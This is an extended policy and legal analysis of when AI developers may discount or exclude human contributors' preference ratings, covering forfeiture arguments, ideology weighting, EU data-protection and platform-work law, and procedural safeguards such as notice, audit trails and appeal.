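Annotators who click at random break an agreement, because they take money for judgements they haven't made. But a developer can justify deleting the clicks without claiming that the annotators have forfeited their standing, since a random click expresses no judgement that anyone could be entitled to have counted. Forfeiture matters only if the developer also wants to discount an annotator's careful work or refuse them new tasks. The developer would then need to check who was at fault, because some annotators rush when they get too little time for each item. Unpaid users who click at random have usually promised nothing, so a developer can ignore their clicks without accusing them of anything.

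A campaign to corrupt training with false ratings is the clearest case of forfeiture. Its members misuse their influence over training, so losing that influence fits the wrong closely. Discounting all of a member's ratings from the period of the campaign can be proportionate, because the member may have mixed honest ratings with false ones to avoid detection, and the developer cannot tell them apart.

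Coordinating ratings isn't wrong in itself. If a church encourages its members to rate answers about religion and they do so honestly, it is acting like a political party that gets its supporters to vote. Members of a campaign do wrong if they submit ratings they don't believe or pretend to be several people. Forfeiture also requires individual fault, so a developer can't treat someone as a saboteur just because their ratings resemble the campaign's.

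The sincere rater doesn't meet even the first condition, because the developer asked for an opinion and the rater gave one. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Wellman evaluates people morally largely by things like their beliefs and desires, but evaluates their actions by objective matters such as whether they violated someone's rights. The rater's beliefs may reflect very badly on them as a person, but choosing between two chatbot answers doesn't take away anyone's vote.

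Calling the choice an attempt to violate rights, because the rater would like the chatbot to spread the view, stretches the word "attempt" too far. Many other people would have to act before anyone lost the vote, and we don't usually say that somebody who answers an opinion poll honestly has attempted to do what they favour. If the rater started giving false ratings to promote the cause, they would be more like the saboteur.

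In Rosebury's outline, people lose protection because of what they have done to somebody, so wanting to silence others is not grounds for losing one's own say, however fitting that may seem. This rater has done nothing to the religious group. Even if they had, the matching penalty would be to lose influence on political questions, not on recipes. Miller (2012), in *Are Human Rights Conditional*, describes debates about whether prisoners should vote. Both sides seem to accept that someone can lose the vote for a grave enough crime, and they disagree about which crimes are grave enough, but holding an opinion is not a crime.

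It's also unclear who could declare the sincere rater's standing lost. If anyone may punish wrongdoers, the developer may, but only if the rater has done wrong. If the authority belongs to the people wronged, it would belong to members of the religious group, and a developer who simply sets a weight hasn't consulted them.

A discount for ideology is therefore not a forfeiture. It could still be permissible if the contributor never had a claim or if something more important outweighs it. Freedom Center's *Visiting Fellow Spotlight*, a profile of Wellman, notes that most theorists of self-defence think strong enough considerations can override a right that someone hasn't forfeited. But a developer who justifies the discount by overriding the contributor's claim can't say that the contributor deserved it. Because the contributor keeps the claim, the developer should choose the method that least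 reduces the contributor's influence.

### The case for an ideology weight

The best practical argument for giving a person less weight is that a repugnant outlook can affect judgements that no content rule would catch, such as choices between news summaries.

In the earlier example of 1,000 contributors with 100 judgements each, a detector flags 45 of the 50 people with illiberal views and 95 others by mistake. Suppose each of the 50 makes five openly objectionable judgements and another 20 that their outlook distorts without any visible sign. Reviewers find all five openly objectionable judgements but miss the other 20. Suppose also that 30 of every contributor's judgements concern religion or politics, including all the objectionable and distorted ones.

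The table counts judgements by their total weight. Before the developer does anything, 1,250 are objectionable or distorted.

| Method | Objectionable or distorted judgements left | Other judgements lost |
|---|---|---|
| Content exclusion | 1,000 | 0 |
| Weight of 0.2 on everything from flagged people | 350 | 10,300 |
| Weight of 0.2 on religion and politics from flagged people | 350 | 2,460 |
| Content exclusion and the weight on religion and politics | 280 | 2,460 |

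If hidden distortion is this common, content exclusion misses most of it, and giving the person less weight on every topic reduces it much further. However, giving them less weight only on religion and politics works just as well and loses less than a quarter as many other judgements. This supports reducing a person's weight on certain topics more than reducing it on all of them.

It also depends on the invented figure of 20 distorted judgements per person. If the figure were two, content exclusion would leave 100 objectionable or distorted judgements and the person weight would leave 98, so the two methods would be about equally effective. The studies of political differences described earlier can't supply a real figure.

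One moral argument for the discount is that other people bear the harm. If the chatbot becomes slightly more likely to treat a religious group as inferior, members of that group suffer, and they never agreed to let this contributor influence what it says about them. The contributor loses little from a discount by comparison. This could outweigh the contributor's claim to equal weight on questions about the group, especially if reviewers can't check the judgements one by one. The argument doesn't extend to the contributor's judgements about recipes, because discounting those protects nobody.

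Defenders can add that influence over a chatbot is not a basic right like the freedom of worship that concerned Rawls, so his strict requirement of a danger to liberty doesn't bind a company choosing training data. This makes a discount easier to justify, but the developer still needs some reason for it. People have no basic right to a place in a photography competition, but the judges would still treat an entrant unfairly if they marked down her landscapes because of her politics.

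### The case against

An ideology weight penalises people for what they believe, even when they have done the task as the developer asked. Its defenders might reply that the weight isn't a penalty, because the developer blames nobody and only wants better data, just as courts keep biased people off juries without punishing them. But a court that excludes someone from one trial because of a prejudice doesn't usually assume they would judge every other case badly. The reply works for judgements that the belief is likely to distort, and the developer needs evidence of that distortion.

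If contributors hid their views to avoid being given less weight, their objectionable judgements would be harder to find. Excluding content also gives people a reason to disguise what they think, but only on the excluded subjects, and they have less to lose by being open.

A further objection to a person weight is that it also discounts judgements that have nothing to do with the belief. Hart's complaint about undercounting has some force against content exclusion, because leaving out even five judgements reduces what a person contributes. Harsanyi's answer is that goodwill can't require anyone to satisfy malice. That answer doesn't justify a person weight, because a discounted judgement may be only a preference for a clearer recipe, which isn't malicious.

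The developer also gets to decide who counts as reasonable. Chang notes that Dworkin's argument for excluding Nazi preferences would lead utilitarians to ignore preferences based on any rival political theory, including Rawls's, which is much more appealing than Nazism. If a philosopher trying to exclude Nazis can end up excluding Rawls's followers, a company could make the same mistake with religious traditionalists or its own critics. A company also has commercial reasons to prefer some opinions. For example, it might find that annotators who want strict regulation of AI disagree with the others, and decide they are extremists.

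Content rules don't remove this power, since somebody has to decide which judgements deny people equal rights. But outsiders can test a published content rule on examples, which is easier than testing a claim about what a particular person believes.

### How the answer depends on the kind of standing

Whether discounting contributors' data for their ideology wrongs them depends on what claim they had before the discount. The table uses the three roles from Coyne's account and lists evidence about facts separately from evidence about the community.

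| Contributor's role | Claim | Does an ideology weight wrong them? | What to do with the five objectionable judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Pay and honest treatment | Not by itself | Exclude them if the designers disagree |
| Giving evidence about facts | To be believed as far as they are reliable | Yes, where their views don't affect their accuracy | Exclude them as evidence if they are inaccurate |
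| Giving evidence about the community | To appear in the results | Yes, and it makes the results misleading | Report them, but don't train the chatbot to follow them |
| Sharing authority over the system | An equal say | Yes, unless they have forfeited it | Exclude them under a rule that applies to everyone |

If contributors only extend the designers' judgement, they have no independent standing to forfeit, unless the developer has promised to count everyone equally.

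When preference data is used as evidence about facts, a developer could fairly give a person less weight on subjects where its tests have found that the person's ideology makes them less accurate. This would not require the person to have forfeited their standing.

Excluding a view for its content can be a mistake when the developer is measuring public opinion, because it hides how many people hold that view. The developer should count those people in the published figures and use one of Goodin's output filters to stop the chatbot from adopting their view.

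Contributors have the strongest claim to be counted when they share authority. Reducing a member's say on every question because of their ideology would take away some of their standing, which a sincere rater has done nothing to forfeit. The group can still refuse to consider proposals that would deny people equal rights, as long as the same limit applies to all members. A member who sells their ratings or joins a campaign of false ones, however, has abused the authority the group gave them. The group could suspend that member from all its decisions for a time, including those on which their political views are ordinary.

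## Legal rules on scoring and excluding people

European law regulates much of what a developer would do to weight contributors by ideology, such as estimating their politics, scoring them and cutting off their work. It doesn't set how much influence a contributor must have over a chatbot. A contributor's legal protection depends largely on whether the weight is used only in training or also affects their work or pay.

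### Estimating someone's politics

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Under Article 9, companies may not process personal data that reveals political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, data the person has clearly made public, or some research. A developer who estimates the probability that a contributor holds an unwanted view is creating such data.

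The Court of Justice of the EU reads Article 9 broadly. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct and whatever the company's purpose. In the earlier example, the 95 people the detector wrongly flagged would have the same protection as the 45 it flagged correctly. The Court also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set. A file that links annotators' names to their answers about abortion could therefore fall under Article 9 even if nobody calculates an ideology score.

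Excluding judgements for their content has a legal advantage over weighting the people who made them. A reviewer can delete an objectionable judgement from a file that no longer shows who made it, but a developer can only weight people if each judgement stays linked to its author.

Austrian Post had used an algorithm to estimate people's party preferences, and a man sued because he was offended by the party it had linked him to. The Court held in 2023 that people can get compensation for a GDPR breach only if they show that it harmed them, although the harm need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. An annotator who never learns about a weight would struggle to show any harm.

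### When a weight counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. A decision based on political opinions needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

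The GDPR's definition of profiling includes using personal data to predict someone's reliability or performance at work, which closely matches what a reliability score does. But Article 22 applies to decisions, and a company can profile people without making a decision about them, so the article doesn't cover every score.

In *SCHUFA* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The EU Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the borrower could be left without an explanation, because the agency wouldn't have to give one and the lender wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

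In their guidelines, European data protection authorities consider an effect significant if, for example, it could seriously change someone's circumstances, last a long time, or exclude or discriminate against them. The table applies these standards to preference data. Its answers are estimates of how the law would apply, because the cases concern credit rather than annotation.

| What happens to the score | Is it an Article 22 decision? |
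|---|---|
| It sets a hidden training weight, and the annotator's pay and tasks stay the same | Probably not |
| It removes a user's thumbs-up clicks from the training data | Probably not |
| Software uses it to stop sending an annotator paid work | Probably, if the work matters to their income |
| The developer sends it to a staffing company, which drops everyone below 0.4 | Probably, and the developer's calculation may itself be the decision |
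| A manager considers it with other evidence and often overrules it | Probably not |

Someone whose feedback is secretly given less weight could argue that this affects them significantly because it discriminates by political opinion. However, one person's clicks rarely change a chatbot noticeably, so the argument would succeed only if a court accepted that unequal treatment is itself a significant effect. The argument would be stronger if the weighting reduced a person's say in a consultation that had promised to count everyone equally.

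In 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled against X for secretly limiting the visibility of Danny Mekić's account. The court found the effect on him significant partly because he used the account for his work. An annotator with a low training weight loses no audience or customers, so the ruling helps them only if the weight also affects their work.

Human involvement must also be real. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that humans had played little more than a symbolic part in Uber's decisions to close drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. A developer couldn't avoid Article 22 by asking an employee to approve hundreds of low scores without looking at them.

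If Article 22 applies, the person is entitled to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to know, in understandable terms, how the company had actually used her data to reach the result. A formula isn't enough, but telling someone how different data would have changed the result may help.

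The annotator in the earlier example, who disagreed with the majority only on politics, scored 0.6 because 40 of their 100 tasks were political. With ten political tasks, they would have scored 0.9. Explaining this to the annotator would tell them much more than giving them the logarithm that turns the score into a vote weight. If the developer claimed the method was a trade secret, it would have to show the protected information to a court or data protection authority, which would then decide how much the annotator could see.

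### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's data laws. One amendment would have rewritten Article 22 to list the cases in which software may decide alone. The change would also have made it easier for a company to say that a contract requires an automated decision, even if a human could have made that decision.

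EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the member states' first compromise appeared to drop this change. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin's summary of that position, *Digital Rulebook* (2026), doesn't mention any change to Article 22. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing wording of Articles 9 and 22 therefore remained in force in December 2026.

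The Council supports a new exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI systems, with added safeguards. The Commission's original version was meant for sensitive data that stays in a dataset despite efforts to keep it out, and developers would generally have to remove any they found. A developer who infers people's politics on purpose would find it hard to rely on such an exception.

A proposed rule on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, could matter more. As Lewis Silkin explain, the same data may be personal for one organisation but not for an independent recipient that has no reasonable way to identify anyone. If a staffing company keeps the annotators' names and gives the developer only worker numbers, the developer could argue that its ideology weights aren't personal data. That argument would be weaker if the developer sent the scores back to the staffing company,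 which could match them to names and use them to decide who gets work.

According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, the privacy group noyb says that under the Council's text, companies would be presumed to have a legitimate interest in processing personal data for AI, so they wouldn't need users' consent. The Council says it has kept high standards of protection. Even on noyb's reading, a legitimate interest would not replace the separate exception required under Article 9.

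### The ban on social scoring

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act has banned certain kinds of social scoring by companies and governments. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. It applies only if the score leads to worse treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to the behaviour, or in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from.

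| Element of the ban | Weight for carelessness | Ideology weight on every subject |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system does the scoring | Often, if software learns the scores from data | Yes, if a trained model infers the ideology |
| It scores people over time | Yes, for a running score | Yes, for a running score, but doubtful for one questionnaire |
| It uses social behaviour or personal characteristics | Arguable | Yes |
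| The score leads to worse treatment | Arguable if pay and tasks stay the same | Arguable if pay and tasks stay the same |
| The treatment is in an unrelated context | No | Possibly, if the data came from outside the project |
| The treatment is unjustified or disproportionate | No, if the discount matches the carelessness | Possibly, especially for recipes and summaries |

The Commission's guidelines on the ban don't require a particular harm, and treating someone less favourably than others can be enough. On that reading, a weight of 0.2 is unfavourable even if the person never notices it. A developer would probably still argue that the ban doesn't cover having a smaller influence on training.

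The developer could also point out that the AI Act exempts the development of AI systems before their release. This exemption may cover the chatbot, but the scoring software is a separate system that the developer is already using on real people. The Act's introduction also protects lawful evaluations that serve a specific purpose, such as checking the quality of someone's work. This could protect a reliability score, but not an ideology score that breaks Article 9 of the GDPR, since that evaluation would be unlawful.

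The ban is therefore a serious risk for a developer who uses someone's social media posts to discount their recipe ratings, and a much smaller one for a developer who ignores random clicks. Breaking the ban can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. For a large company, the limit is whichever is higher.

### Annotators as platform workers

The most specific protection for paid annotators comes from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive. People often associate it with delivery riders and taxi drivers, but it also applies to work done entirely online. A company is a digital labour platform if it:

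- provides a service at least partly by electronic means
- does so at a customer's request
- organises paid work by individuals as an essential part of the service
- uses automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them

Many online annotation platforms seem to meet this definition. The European Union mentions microwork platforms that give out small tasks "such as tagging" in the directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose. The customer can be the platform itself or another company in the same group, so an AI developer that runs its own annotation platform could also be covered.

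The work must take place in the EU, but the platform can be based anywhere. An annotator in Ireland who works for a Californian platform is covered, but one in Kenya doing the same tasks isn't. Unpaid users who click thumbs-up aren't covered either, and the recitals exclude companies that organise volunteers. Community Notes raters would therefore have to rely on other laws.

Article 7 bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision systems to process personal data in order to infer political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs. The rule applies from the start of recruitment and protects self-employed annotators as well as employees. Any system that evaluates someone's work electronically counts as a monitoring system, so the ban can apply even if the resulting score has no significant effect. This makes Article 7 stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR when a platform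 secretly weights annotators by ideology.

A platform that asks annotators about their politics, rather than inferring it, still needs an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR. According to the recitals of the Platform Work Directive, platforms shouldn't rely on consent, the most obvious exception, because workers often can't refuse it without putting their work at risk.

The ban applies even when a platform has good intentions. A platform couldn't infer annotators' politics to check whether its filters were removing annotators on one side, or to group them by outlook in a model like NUTMEG. It could still compare an annotator's answers with their earlier ones, since that doesn't require estimating what they believe.

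Article 7 also leaves a gap when the developer and the platform are separate companies. It binds the platform, so a developer that receives finished annotations and infers the annotators' politics itself may be outside the directive. The GDPR would still apply to that developer unless it could show that its data weren't personal.

### Explanations and human review for annotators

Platforms must tell annotators which automated systems they use, what data the systems consider and how much the main factors count. Annotators must receive the information that directly concerns them by their first working day, and applicants must receive it before an automated selection process begins. The information must also cover all types of automated decisions that affect annotators "in any manner". An annotator could argue that this includes decisions about training weights, but the platform may reply that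 a weight affects the model rather than the annotator.

The rules are clearer when someone loses work. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an annotator's account. According to the recitals, restricting an account includes limiting access to tasks, so a platform can't avoid the rule by leaving the account open but sending no more work.

Suppose an annotator in Italy has a low reliability score, and a manager decides to stop sending her tasks from 1 March. If an automated system supported the decision, the platform must give her written reasons by that day and provide a contact person who can discuss them. If she asks for a review on 5 March, she must get a written reply with proper reasons by 19 March. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that isn't possible, compensate her.

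These rights would conflict with some of the secrecy that contractors described to 404 Media. The contractors said reviewers weren't allowed to tell people why they were suspected of using AI. But the duty to explain covers only decisions that an automated system made or supported, so a platform could argue that it doesn't apply when a reviewer simply reads the work and finds it suspicious. Contractors in that position might have to rely on their contracts or on national employment law.

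Courts can order a platform to disclose evidence, including confidential information. This would help someone who suspects a hidden score but can't see the software. A platform that breaks the rules on automated management can be fined up to the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

### Which countries have adopted the directive

EU countries had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian news report based on research by EUobserver. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden already met parts of the directive, while Cyprus and Malta had laws on platform workers' employment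 status.

Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), published two days before the deadline, reported that eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft. According to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, had asked the government for a bill in September.

The delay matters because a directive generally can't be used directly against a private company. An annotator in Germany can't sue a platform just for breaking Article 7, although German courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. The annotator might also be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay. The Commission can take late countries to court, but that doesn't give the annotator an immediate right to an explanation. The GDPR's protections already apply because it needs no national law to take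 effect.

Some countries may also weaken existing protections when they do act. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) reports a warning from Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, that Czechia might use the directive as an opportunity to reduce labour rights in other sectors.

### Suspending people who misuse complaints

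Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to stop processing notices and complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. The platform must warn them first, and the suspension can last only for a reasonable period.

The platform must assess each case individually and consider how many unfounded complaints the person sent, what share of their total complaints these were, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what the person intended. If one person sends 12 unfounded complaints out of 15 in a month and another sends 12 out of 600, the shares are 80% and 2%, so the platform has a much better reason to suspend the first person.

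A complaint is manifestly unfounded only if an ordinary person could see that it is unfounded without detailed analysis. Disagreeing with a classifier about whether a joke is offensive wouldn't meet that standard. The platform's terms must also explain its policy, give examples, and state how long suspensions last.

Article 23 probably doesn't govern thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, because they aren't legal notices or complaints. Still, lawmakers used it to address a similar problem without allowing secret or permanent exclusion. Meta didn't describe any warning to users whose feedback its BlenderBot 3 filter discarded.

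### Losing the vote

Voting bans for prisoners are the best-known example of people losing a say because of wrongdoing. John Hirst, who was serving a life sentence for manslaughter, challenged a British law that took the vote from all convicted prisoners, about 48,000 people at the time. In *Hirst v United Kingdom (No. 2)* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 12 votes to 5 that the law violated the right to free elections because it was "general, automatic and indiscriminate". The ban applied regardless of the crime, the length of the sentence or the prisoner's circumstances.

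The Court later accepted narrower bans. In *Scoppola v Italy (No. 3)* (2012), it upheld an Italian law that removed the vote for certain offences and for sentences of at least three years. The ban lasted five years for the shorter of these sentences and was permanent for the longer ones, but people with a permanent ban could apply to get the vote back three years after completing their sentence if they had behaved well. The Court didn't require a judge to consider the voting ban separately in each case.

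In *Kalda v Estonia (No. 2)* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation when Estonia applied a voting ban on all convicted prisoners to a man serving life. One reason was that Estonian courts had considered whether the ban was proportionate in his case. The United Kingdom also kept most of its ban, letting only a small number of prisoners vote while on temporary release.

These cases give only limited support to contributors. The right to free elections doesn't cover influence over a chatbot, and the Court gives countries considerable freedom even to restrict voting itself. But all these bans followed a criminal conviction. An ideology weight would apply to people who have done nothing illegal, and it would treat a mild supporter of a view the same as a violent one if both crossed the cut-off.

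German law comes closer to taking away rights for extremism. Under Article 18 of the constitution, people who abuse certain basic rights, such as freedom of expression, to fight the free democratic order can forfeit those rights. Privately holding an extreme opinion isn't enough. The Federal Constitutional Court must declare the forfeiture and decide its extent, and it can also remove the person's vote while the forfeiture lasts. The court rejected all four applications it received between 1952 and 1996.

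### Orders against vexatious litigants

A vexatious litigant is someone who repeatedly brings baseless legal cases. In England and Wales, the High Court can make an order against a person who has done this "habitually and persistently and without any reasonable ground". The person then needs a judge's permission to start new proceedings. The judge can give it if the new case has reasonable grounds and isn't an abuse of the court's process.

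Courts can also make more limited civil restraint orders. An extended order lasts for a fixed period and covers only matters connected with the earlier disputes, so someone who keeps suing a neighbour over a fence could still sue an employer for unpaid wages. A judge can make a general order covering other subjects if an extended order wouldn't be enough.

Court orders against vexatious litigants are the best legal support for treating a contributor differently because of their record. They let a court respond to a pattern that might not be obvious from any single claim, a problem similar to hidden distortion in preference data. But a vexatious litigant with a good claim can still win in full, since the court examines the claim more carefully without reducing its value to a fifth. The equivalent for preference data would be to check a contributor's later judgements before using them, and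 to count the sound ones at full weight.

| Rule | Reason for the loss | What the person loses | When it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| British voting ban in *Hirst* | A prison sentence of any length | The vote | On release |
| Italian voting ban in *Scoppola* | A serious sentence or certain offences | The vote | After five years, or on application after good behaviour |
| Order against a vexatious litigant | Repeated baseless cases | The freedom to sue without permission | On a fixed date, or when a court lifts it |
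| Article 23 suspension | Frequent, obviously unfounded complaints | The processing of further complaints | After a reasonable period |
| Ideology weight of 0.2 | An opinion, or a software estimate of one | 80% of the person's influence on every subject | When the developer changes the weight |

American courts also limit when a person can be stopped from suing. In *De Long v. Hennessey* (1990), a federal appeals court held that such an order requires notice and a chance to respond, a record of the earlier cases, and a finding that they were frivolous or harassing. The order must also be no broader than the problem.

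### Political opinions at work in Europe and the United States

*Redfearn v United Kingdom* (2012) concerned Arthur Redfearn, whose employer dismissed him after he was elected as a councillor for the British National Party, a far-right party that then admitted only white members. He drove disabled passengers, most of them of Asian origin, and nobody had complained about his work. He hadn't worked there long enough to claim unfair dismissal.

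The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour by four votes to three. It found that the United Kingdom should have given him a way to ask a court whether dismissing him for his political affiliation was proportionate, but it didn't decide that the employer had to keep him. Annotators who are employees could make a similar argument if they were dismissed for their politics. If they kept their jobs but their ratings were secretly given less weight, that would be much harder to challenge.

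Contractors and users have less protection in the United States. The First Amendment restricts the government, so it doesn't stop a private company from discounting people's opinions. A developer might even claim that the First Amendment protects its own choices. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's selection and arrangement of other people's posts as protected expression. Choosing training data is a different activity, though, and a court might not protect it in the same way.

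Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, but not political opinion. It generally protects employees but not independent contractors, and many companies classify annotators as contractors. A contractor could challenge racial discrimination under a separate law on equal rights in contracts. Some states also have rules on political activity. California, for example, bars employers from controlling employees' political activities. These state rules may not cover contractors either.

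The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. California's privacy law covers contractors as well as employees. Rules due to apply from January 2027 will require many companies to give notice and an explanation when they use automated systems for significant decisions about independent contracting work. A hidden weight that changes neither an annotator's work nor their pay would probably not count as a significant decision. California's law treats religious and philosophical beliefs as sensitive personal information, but not political opinions.

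Users' legal protection depends mostly on what a company has told them. If a developer promises to count every rating equally but secretly gives some less weight, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the promise as deceptive. A developer that promises nothing about how it counts ratings avoids most of that risk.

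## Procedural safeguards for person weights

If a hidden weight doesn't affect anyone's pay, a developer can often obey the law without telling contributors about it, hearing from them or checking for mistakes. Lawyers have proposed fair procedures for similar cases, where governments use software to cut off benefits and companies use it to score borrowers.

Due process is the legal principle that officials must follow a fair procedure before taking something important from a person, which usually means telling them and letting them respond. In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) describes government software that ended people's welfare benefits without recording why, and programmers who accidentally changed the rules when they turned them into code. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) extend the argument for due process to private scores such as credit ratings. They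 argue that its values should guide how society oversees scoring, but don't claim that American law already requires due process from private companies. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer who weights contributors.

### The interest, the risk of error and the cost

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court decided that the government didn't have to hold a full hearing before stopping someone's disability payments. It considered three factors:

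- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how far more procedure would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of more procedure

Suppose an annotator who is wrongly dropped loses $2,000 of work. If 30% of the people a filter flags are innocent, and human review would cut wrongful removals to 10% of those flagged, the review saves an average of $400 per flagged person, so a $60 review is clearly worth it. The same review would be hard to justify for a user who would lose only the influence of three thumbs-up clicks.

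Citron thinks courts apply this test badly to software because they look at one case at a time. Say an expert would charge $50,000 to examine the filter, and the resulting correction would lower the share of wrongful removals from 30% to 15%. That saves $300 in a single case, so a court would refuse to require the examination. But once a programmer has corrected the code, every later case benefits at almost no extra cost. Over 500 flagged annotators, the correction saves $150,000.

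Review should come before training whenever possible, because a model trained without someone's judgements stays that way until the next training run. Lost money can be repaid later. People who won a later hearing under the rules in *Mathews v. Eldridge* received all the payments they had missed, and a developer can also pay an annotator for lost work. Citron adds that officials can expect programming errors, so they can't treat them as freak accidents to compensate afterwards. A developer can likewise expect a filter to flag some honest people.

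The procedure for giving someone less weight should reflect what they were promised as well as any financial loss. A member of a public consultation loses no income if their vote counts as only a fifth of a vote, but the organisers promised them a say.

| Who is affected | What they could lose | Suitable procedure |
|---|---|---|
| A user whose clicks a filter discards | A small influence on training | A published rule, a notice in the account, and checks on a random sample of cases |
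| An annotator with a lower training weight and the same pay | Influence, and any standing they have on the task | Individual notice with reasons, evidence of conduct, and a written appeal |
| An annotator who may lose paid work | Income | The same, plus human review before the work stops and back pay after a successful appeal |
| A member of a public consultation | An equal say | Notice, reasons and an independent decision before the organisers use the results |

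### When content exclusion is enough

Before reducing anyone's weight, a developer should check whether content exclusion would solve the problem. It usually will if reviewers can find the objectionable judgements. The contributor should still get notice and a way to challenge the exclusion.

Content exclusion doesn't work against random clicking, because a random click can't be identified by its content. It also works poorly against campaigns that mix false ratings with honest ones, and against a bias that shows only across hundreds of choices. In these cases a developer may need a person weight, but it should cover only the affected topic or period unless there is evidence of a wider problem.

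### Published grounds

The developer should publish its reasons for giving people less weight, such as random clicking, submitting a chatbot's answers, running duplicate accounts or giving deliberately false ratings. It should also say whether it lowers anyone's weight for their opinions and, if it does, defend the practice.

Secret criteria for scoring people can have little to do with the score's stated purpose. Citron and Pasquale describe a 2008 US Federal Trade Commission case against a credit provider that had reduced people's credit using an undisclosed score. The score penalised certain card purchases, including personal counselling.

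Publishing a rule isn't enough if the code does something else. A developer might sincerely promise to discount only carelessness, and then use a reliability score that discounts disagreement. Citron recommends running invented cases with known correct outcomes through the software before launch and after every change of policy. For person weights, the test cases could include:

- a rater who clicks at random
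- a rater who always picks the first answer
- a careful rater who disagrees with the majority on every political question
- a careful rater with only 15 completed items

The first two raters should get less weight, and the last two should keep theirs. The Dawid–Skene procedure would fail this test if enough of the third rater's tasks were political.

Citron also suggests boards through which the public can comment on a system's design, and points to Denver's welfare reform board, which included welfare recipients. A developer could let annotators comment on the grounds for reducing a person's weight and suggest test cases. Annotators would probably know better than the engineers why an honest person might look careless.

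### Evidence of conduct

The evidence for giving someone a low weight should not depend on whether they share the majority's opinions. Fleisig and colleagues suggest test questions and timing records, which meet this requirement, but they also cite research showing that genuine annotators sometimes fail attention checks for innocent reasons.

Suppose an honest annotator fails any given check 5% of the time. Over ten checks, that annotator has a 40% chance of failing at least one, but only about a 1% chance of failing three or more. Someone who clicks at random on ten two-option checks has a 94% chance of failing at least three. A developer who removes people after a single failure will therefore lose a large share of its honest workers. Waiting for the third failure keeps nearly all of them and still catches most of the random clickers.

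Checks should have answers that people of any political outlook would accept. A question about whether a joke is offensive is a bad attention check, even if everyone on the developer's team agrees on the answer. Repeated items can cover disputed topics, subject to the earlier cautions about small samples and honest changes of mind.

### Notice, reasons and a record

To explain a weight, a developer has to know how the software produced it. Citron proposes audit trails that record the facts and rules behind each step of an automated decision, and who entered or assessed those facts. For a person weight, the record would contain the items used, the results of the checks, the version of the scoring software, the weight before and after the change, and the reviewer's name. No one should be able to alter the record later.

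Under American credit law, a company can give reasons without explaining much. Credit bureaus have to disclose the key factors behind a score, but these can be phrases such as "too many revolving accounts", which Citron and Pasquale say also apply to many people with high scores. The law doesn't require the bureau to reveal how much each factor mattered. Telling an annotator that their work had "quality issues" would be just as unhelpful.

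A better notice would tell the annotator that they changed their answers on 9 of 20 repeated items, that the typical annotator changes 3, and that their weight on those topics will fall to 0.5 for two months. It would list the items, or similar ones if the developer needs to reuse the originals, and explain how to respond.

Citron and Pasquale also suggest letting people see how different choices would have changed their scores. They give the example of a Canadian government website where would-be immigrants can enter different scenarios and see whether they might qualify. An annotator could use a similar tool to find out what their score would have been without the political items.

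### Human review and appeal

Software can count how often someone contradicts themselves, but a person should decide what the contradictions mean. Citron argues that officials shouldn't automate decisions that depend on extenuating circumstances the software can't anticipate. An annotator might contradict themselves because they had too little time, misunderstood the instructions or shared an account with a relative.

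People who review automated decisions tend to assume the computer is right, a tendency Citron calls automation bias. She recommends training reviewers about it and making them explain in detail how far they relied on the software. For person weights, the developer could also have reviewers read a sample of the annotator's work before seeing the score.

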